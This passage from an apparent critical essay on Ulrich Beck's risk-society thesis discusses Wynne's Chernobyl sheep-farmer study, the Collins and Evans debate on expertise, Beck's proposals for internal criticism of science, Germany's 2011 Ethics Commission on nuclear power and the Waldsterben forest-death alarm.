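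The scientists had based their model on the wrong soil, alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't absorb it. In the acid peat of the hills, the caesium stayed mobile, went back into the grass and contaminated the sheep again.

Meanwhile the farmers could hardly follow the official advice. Experts told them to keep the lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but there was so little of it that, as one farmer said, the valley would be "reduced to a desert in days". The government then let farmers sell contaminated sheep if they marked them, and the price of marked sheep collapsed. To test whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would protect the sheep, scientists spread it on plots and fenced some sheep in on them. The farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition in enclosures, which would spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned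 the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

Many farmers also suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby nuclear site at Sellafield, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The scientists answered that they could identify the source by the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield, because caesium-134 decays faster. At first they presented the results as clear proof that Sellafield was not the source. Later they admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

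The farmers were right about sheep and pasture and had good reasons to distrust the confident statements about Sellafield, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted how caesium would behave in peat. Only further research showed how it behaved, and some ecologists told Wynne that they had warned the government at the time. Better communication among the experts might therefore have prevented part of the failure.

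### Had the public ever trusted the experts?

The sheep farmers had lived beside Sellafield for decades without much open protest. Beck assumes that science could rely on a believing public until the 1960s, which would make the farmers' silence a sign of trust. Wynne thinks this reading confuses trust with dependence. He is mainly criticizing Giddens, but the objection applies to Beck as well.

One farmer compared the official scientists to a doctor giving an injection, because a patient can't argue with the doctor. Others, who had relatives or neighbours working at Sellafield, kept their suspicions to themselves. Wynne also cites a study of people living near hazardous chemical plants, who said they would go to the company first for information about the danger, although they trusted it less than any other source. A survey that asked only where they would go would have made them look trusting.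 In another study Wynne cites, the sociologist Ian Welsh found widespread public distrust of the British nuclear industry well before the 1970s, when commentators usually say the distrust began.

If Wynne is right, reflexive scientization gave existing doubters some scientists to quote and a public dispute to join, rather than turning believers into doubters. This damages Beck's history of public opinion more than his account of scientific authority, because officials could ignore doubts that people expressed only at home.

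### Where should participation stop?

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, agree that the scientists should have listened to the sheep farmers, but they ask how many more people should count as experts. In their view, sociologists had shown that certified scientists are not the only people with relevant technical knowledge, but had not explained why everyone shouldn't then count as an expert. Collins and Evans reject the term "lay expertise", since a layperson is by definition not an expert. They call the farmers experience-based experts, meaning members of small groups with particular experience who have a specialist skill but no certificate for it. A physicist who knows nothing about hill farming or caesium in soil has no more technical say than any other citizen.

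Collins and Evans also distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss it intelligently with those who work in it. The farmers could contribute knowledge about sheep on contaminated hills. The scientists needed only to learn enough about hill farming to use that knowledge, but they seemed reluctant. Collins and Evans suggest that a Greenpeace scientist, or someone like Wynne, might have presented the farmers' case in terms the scientists would accept.

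Under this scheme, citizens without special experience keep their political rights, but Collins and Evans separate those rights from the technical discussion. The German parents would probably fall mostly on the political side, because watching their children's attacks did not make them experts on what sulphur dioxide does to an airway. The scheme is less helpful when people disagree about which experience is relevant. Collins and Evans admit they have almost nothing to say about this, beyond observing that a sheep farmer's knowledge connects with a radiation ecologist's and an astrologer's doesn't. The pesticide committee would have needed guidance on this when the farm workers handed over their file.

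Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, replies that the main question was never who knows better. Official bodies tend to define disputes about new technologies as disputes about risk, and then conclude that anyone who still objects must have misunderstood the risk. But someone might accept every finding about the safety of genetically modified crops and still object to a few companies owning the seed. Wynne thinks every citizen is qualified to help decide what the issue is. That doesn't qualify them to settle specialist questions, and he denies ever saying it does.

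Collins and Evans would leave the objection about seed companies to politics. Wynne answers that the technical advice already contains political choices, and the herbicide case supports him. "No risk under the correct conditions" sounded like toxicology but included an assumption about working conditions on farms. However, the people who exposed that assumption had sprayed the fields themselves, and Collins and Evans would admit such experience to the technical debate.

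In *Accounting for expertise*, Durant (2008) objects that Wynne replaces one divide between experts and the public with another, in which lay people can reflect on themselves and experts can't. Wynne replies that the difference comes from power, not from inborn qualities. He argues that people examine their own position more when they have less power, and that scientists who challenge each other in research do so less when they speak for the authorities. This answers the charge that he treats experts as unreflective by nature. But Wynne studied cases in which people were already contesting official science, and these cases can't show how often experts in authority question their own assumptions.

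### Likelihood, acceptability and the right to decide

How likely a harm is, whether it is acceptable and who decides are separate questions. For the sulphur dioxide limit, epidemiologists are best qualified to estimate how many more children fall ill at 400 micrograms than at 200, provided they know where the peaks are. Their estimate doesn't settle whether cheaper electricity is worth the extra illness, and Beck is right that they have no special authority on that question.

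That doesn't mean the parents should decide, because people who pay for the filters or work at the power station also have something at stake. A national vote would include everyone, but Beck's phrase about what is acceptable "to the population" doesn't account for how unevenly the smoke is spread. Because they live in the wooded suburbs, most voters might find 400 micrograms acceptable.

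## How Beck would organize criticism of science and technology

In *Science Beyond Truth and Enlightenment*, Beck rejects scientists' standard reason for leaving others to look for a technology's dangers. Scientists have long said they can't answer for the consequences of their results because other people apply them in ways scientists neither control nor foresee. Beck calls the unforeseeability of consequences a fairy tale. "The stork does not bring consequences", he writes, and he argues that people make them, partly in the laboratory.

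Beck separates the actual effects of a technology from its possible effects. The actual effects become harder to predict as science grows more specialized and more people have a say in how it is applied. The possible effects become easier to estimate because the study of side effects is now a field of its own. A chemist who develops a pesticide can't say how much of it breast milk will contain in thirty years. But since DDT, chemists have known that a compound may accumulate there if it dissolves in fat and breaks down slowly, and they can test for both properties before anyone sprays it. The chemist's inability to predict the actual effects therefore doesn't excuse a failure to test for possible ones.

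Beck adds that anticipating effects makes the outcome even less predictable, because researchers who expect trouble over a side effect change what they investigate and where they stop. He gives no example, and the opposite can also happen. A firm that abandons a compound after finding that it accumulates makes the outcome easier to predict. The argument against the excuse doesn't depend on Beck's added claim.

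Beck goes too far when he says that knowledge of side effects is "always (potentially) present". The makers of CFCs could honestly say until 1974 that they did not know CFCs endangered the ozone layer, but not after that. Beck's argument still supports a duty to look for the kinds of harm that people have learned to expect from earlier technologies.

Looking for causes also weakens what Beck calls objective constraints, conditions people present as technically or economically unavoidable. Once scientists trace a pollutant to one step in a factory's process, and somebody knows another way to do that step, continuing to emit the pollutant becomes a decision the owners have to defend. The alternative may still be expensive, and Beck admits that people can't arrange everything as they like.

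### Three tests of research

Beck focuses on scientific research itself and proposes three tests for it. He doesn't hold scientists responsible for everything society does with their results, and he doesn't think it would help much if more of them advised governments.

Beck would ask whether research removes the causes of a problem or treats its symptoms. His examples are diabetes, cancer and heart disease. Society could reduce stress at work, pollution and bad diets, but has mostly chosen drugs. Treating symptoms creates markets, so industry can earn money from problems it helped to cause. The test is crude when applied to medicine, because no change of diet or working conditions is known to prevent type 1 diabetes, and people who have it need insulin. It suits pollution better, since a town that finds solvent in its wells can either stop the leak or keep purifying the water forever.

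Beck thinks engineers should choose technologies that let people make mistakes and correct them, because the best-confirmed theory of all is that human beings get things wrong. Nuclear power is his counterexample, since it commits people to dealing with its waste for so long that the words on the warning signs may change their meaning. Scientists routinely doubt their theories, but engineers defend their reactors with a certainty that no scientist would claim for a theory. Beck argues that the greater the possible disaster, the more pressure engineers feel to present themselves as infallible, and the less they can learn. This is a shrewd point about incentives, since an operator who has promised that an accident can't happen has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss.

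But Beck applies the test of reversibility only to nuclear power. Much of the carbon dioxide from a coal-fired power station stays in the air for centuries. A country that closes its reactors while it still burns coal is choosing between two irreversible options, so a preference for reversible ones doesn't help it decide. Beck's own alternative, decentralized energy, could not have replaced either in 1986.

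Beck wants researchers to specialize in chains of problems in which each specialist's solution creates a problem for the next. In his example, the chemical industry produces toxic waste and puts it in dumps, which contaminate the groundwater. Waterworks then add chemicals to purify the water, and if these make people ill, doctors prescribe medicines that have side effects of their own. Beck also wants researchers to compare alternative approaches from start to finish before society adopts one. In farming, for example, they would compare ever stronger pesticides with crop rotation, which also needs research, but of a different kind. He does not say how crop rotation would affect harvests or food prices.

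Beck acknowledges that he has illustrated rather than proved that science can change in this way. He also writes that nobody has a recipe for it.

### Sub-politics and the limits of parliament

In *Opening Up the Political*, the book's last chapter, Beck turns from research to power. Citizens elect the people who decide on taxes and pensions, but firms and laboratories decide without a public vote whether to automate an industry or alter genes. Beck calls such decisions sub-politics because they change society as much as laws do without passing through democratic institutions.

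Beck thinks people accepted this division because they equated technical progress with social progress. He writes that "progress replaces voting". People went on accepting it while technology mostly raised living standards and the harm seemed small by comparison. Their acceptance weakened in the 1970s, when reactors and genetic engineering raised the prospect of changes on a scale that parliaments had never debated. Politicians now had to answer to voters for dangers that firms had produced and that politicians could hardly control, while the firms were accountable mainly to the market.

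Beck shares the aim of debating technology before the money is spent, but he expects parliamentary control to create bureaucratic obstacles to research. The proposals he discusses include parliamentary checks on companies' plans and "modernization parliaments" in which experts from several disciplines would examine and approve those plans. He also considers an ecological version of the welfare state, with an insurance scheme for people made ill by pollution, who would no longer have to prove which factory was to blame. He expects this to lead to rule by scientific authorities.

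Beck's main objection is that modern society has no control centre. Courts, companies, newspapers, citizens' groups and families all take decisions that a government can't take for them, and he regards this dispersal of power as an achievement of democracy. He warns that people who expect the government to steer everything will mistake its dependence on others for weakness and may call for a "strong hand".

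Parliaments and governments can still control a particular technology. In 1987, a year after the German edition appeared, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, and they later phased them out almost completely. But they were acting on a danger that two chemists had already discovered. Governments are much better placed to ban known hazards than to find unknown ones, and Beck's proposals are mainly about finding the unknown ones.

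### The right to criticize one's own profession

Beck wants strong, independent courts and media, but doesn't think they are enough. Judges and journalists often lack the technical knowledge to spot a risk or a way of avoiding it, so the critics have to come from inside the fields themselves. "Only when medicine opposes medicine, nuclear physics opposes nuclear physics", he writes, can outsiders understand and judge what is coming out of the laboratories.

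He therefore wants legal protection for alternative assessments, for alternative ways of practising a profession, and for arguments within firms about the effects of their work. Engineers should be free to report the risks they see and help to produce. People should fight for the right to criticize their profession or employer as they once fought for the right to strike. Before researchers take a contested step, they should have to debate it with other disciplines, in forums that don't yet exist. Beck calls the design of these forums "a completely unwritten page" and doesn't propose one. Politicians would set the legal framework, check that the rules apply to everyone and try to bring about agreement.

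Part of this has since become law. In 2019 the European Union required its members to protect people who report breaches of EU law in many fields, and Germany passed its own act in 2023. These laws mostly concern illegal conduct, so they help an engineer who reports that a plant is secretly dumping waste but offer much less to one who thinks a licensed plant is dangerous. Beck had the licensed plant in mind too, since he held that much industrial harm is legal. His scheme also depends heavily on parliaments, because an employee has no right to criticize an employer until a legislature grants it.

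### The Ethics Commission of 2011

Twenty-five years after the book, Beck took part in something close to the debate he had called for. Less than six months before the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the German government had extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. After the accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel shut down the seven oldest reactors and an eighth with technical problems, at first temporarily, and asked two bodies for advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, examined the plants. An Ethics Commission of 17 members, including Beck, had eight weeks to consider how Germany should decide about its energy supply.

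The technical experts reported on 17 May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failure, according to the Federal Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission-report about nuclear power plants*. Designers in Germany had allowed for floods expected once in 100,000 years, while the Japanese plant could not withstand a tsunami expected about once in 1,000 years. The experts found no uniform pattern by age, because operators had fitted some older plants with extra emergency systems. They admitted that they had lacked the time to derive their criteria from scientific analysis and had mostly postulated them.

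Readers of the expert commission's findings drew opposite conclusions. *Report from an expert commission on the safety of reactors* (2011), published by the Polish research institute OSW, said that none of the 17 reactors had passed. DW reported that the plants could withstand most disasters and that the experts had not recommended closing any particular one. The case is a strong example for Beck of a finding that leaves the decision to its users.

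Schreurs (2014), a member of the Ethics Commission, writes in *The Ethics of Nuclear Energy* that it included specialists in ethics, risk and the environment, a cardinal and a bishop, former politicians, and the head of the chemical company BASF, a huge consumer of electricity. Merkel appointed nobody from the environmental organizations or the nuclear industry, and Schreurs thinks this was perhaps to keep ideology out of the discussions. Both sides still got a hearing. DW's *Ethical question* reports that at a public session in April, the head of the power company E.ON warned against a rash exit from nuclear power. Matthes (2011), in *Gesellschaftliche Aspekte einer sicheren Energieversorgung*, spoke for the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, and put the possible damage from an accident at more than 1,000 times the financial cover that operators had to provide.

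Members of the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply disagreed about how to assess the risk of a nuclear disaster. Engineers commonly multiply the damage by its probability, so a disaster that would cost a trillion euros and has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each year counts the same as a certain loss of 10 million euros a year. In the commission's report, *Germany's energy transition* (2011), one camp rejects this comparison for nuclear power, arguing that nobody can set limits to the worst case or learn from it by trial and error, and that nobody has the right to impose it on others. The other camp argues that every energy source carries risks and that society has to compare them, including their probabilities.

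Neither camp persuaded the other, but they agreed on the practical conclusion that Germany should close its reactors as soon as less risky sources could replace them, and that it could do so within ten years. The comparing camp's agreement depended on the claim that renewable energy and greater efficiency carry lower risks to health and the environment. The members attributed this claim to "almost all scientific studies", without naming any at that point.

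The arrangement matches Beck's principles in one important respect, since engineers assessed how robust the reactors were and a more varied group discussed what the country should accept. Its timing does not match them, because Beck wanted such debates before the decisive steps, and Germany had opened its first nuclear power station in 1962.

Thess (2021), a professor of energy storage, makes the most serious criticism in *Energiewende*. He examined how the eight professors on the commission had worked, not whether the exit was right. His main complaints are that their task was not open-ended and that they worked without a proper risk analysis. In particular, he asks whether they weighed faster climate change without nuclear power against slower climate change with it. The members accepted fossil fuels only on condition that Germany kept to its environmental targets. This is not the comparison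 Thess wanted, because a country can meet its targets and still save more lives by closing its coal plants before its reactors.

The complaint about the task also has support. World Nuclear News, an outlet close to the industry, noted in *British, Finnish and German nuclear safety reports* that Merkel was already preparing a new nuclear exit before the commission had reported. In the left-wing weekly Jungle World, Ströhlein's *Das Restrisiko aktualisieren* mocked ethics commissions as ideological trimmings for awkward decisions. The commission's unanimity can't show whether its members persuaded each other or Merkel picked people who would agree.

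A commentary in Worldcrunch objected that the issue was a matter of practical and technical common sense, not ethics. This objection is much weaker, because no test of a reactor can show how much risk one generation should be allowed to leave to the next. The commentary also quoted a former president of the Constitutional Court who called Merkel's temporary shutdown illegal. In 2013 the courts ruled that the shutdown had been unlawful for the Biblis plant. Independent courts, one of the pillars Beck relied on, therefore did correct the government, but too late to affect the nuclear exit.

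### The forests that did not die

Beck's proposals assume that critics who get a hearing will find real errors. His own example of the "dying forests" tests this assumption. He mentions it in passing, as a risk so well established that politicians could no longer deny it. In the early 1980s many German scientists believed air pollution was killing the forests, and *Waldsterben* (forest death) became a household term. Some of these scientists expected every spruce and fir on the observation plots in Baden-Württemberg to be dead by 1992.

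The forests survived. In *The air pollution/forest decline connection*, the Munich botanist Kandler concluded that a decade of research, mainly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, contradicted the claim that pollution was causing widespread decline. The Independent reported on a review by Kandler and John Innes, who found that later surveys had not confirmed that forests were dying over large areas. According to Faszination Forschung's *Study Highlights Forest growth Trends from 1870 to the Present* (2014), Munich researchers studied plots measured since 1870 and found that trees have grown markedly faster since the 1960s. The cause is still disputed, according to *Tree growth on the fast track*.

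The alarm probably didn't save the forests. In 1983 the West German government ordered large power stations to cut their sulphur emissions, and the air became much cleaner, but the faster growth had begun some twenty years earlier, when pollution was heavy. Trees that were gaining wood throughout the period were not, on the whole, about to die. Fast growth doesn't prove that a tree is healthy, since nitrogen from polluted air can act as a fertilizer, but it is very hard to reconcile with a forecast of general collapse.

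The critics were partly right. Scientists had found a real mechanism, though they greatly overestimated how widely it applied. On the heights of the Erzgebirge, downwind of the Bohemian power stations, pollution destroyed whole forests. *Forest growth responds more to air pollution than soil acidification* (2023) used the tree rings of Czech spruces to show that air pollution had a dominant influence on the health of those forests.

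The correction came from other scientists, much as Beck would have wanted. The alarm had led West Germany to begin annual surveys of forest damage in 1983, which later provided evidence against the worst predictions. But the correction took about ten years. Beck's idea of who needs protection is also one-sided. He imagines a critic who warns of a danger that an employer or profession denies, but a botanist who doubted in 1984 that the forests were dying needed the same protection, because he faced a worried public and colleagues with research money at stake.

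### Who pays, and who ends the dispute?

Beck warned of feudalization, but his proposals give critics a right to speak and say little about how they would pay for research. The Öko-Institut grew out of the protests against a planned reactor at Wyhl in the 1970s, and its founders wanted scientists who did not depend on the state or industry. Today it depends largely on research contracts, many of them from ministries. A ministry that commissions counter-experts also chooses their questions, though this doesn't make the institute's work unsound. Beck's protections would also benefit firms. The tobacco companies' scientists could have presented their reports as alternative assessments and demanded a hearing.

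Beck is equally vague about how a dispute should end. Collins and Evans ask where participation should stop. A similar question is when assessment should stop, since a company that profits from delay can keep requesting more. Beck gives politicians the job of producing consensus but doesn't say what they should do when there is none.

The two German cases suggest setting a date for the decision and letting the research go on, though Beck doesn't draw this conclusion himself. The government ordered the power stations to clean their smoke in 1983, while scientists were still arguing about the trees. The filters were worth having even though the worst forecasts proved wrong, because sulphur dioxide also harms lungs and lakes. Setting a date works less well when a decision is hard to undo, as closing a reactor is by Beck's own test. In 2022, after Russia had cut its gas deliveries, the German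 government let the last three reactors run a few months longer, until April 2023, but it could not readily bring back the plants that their owners were already taking apart.
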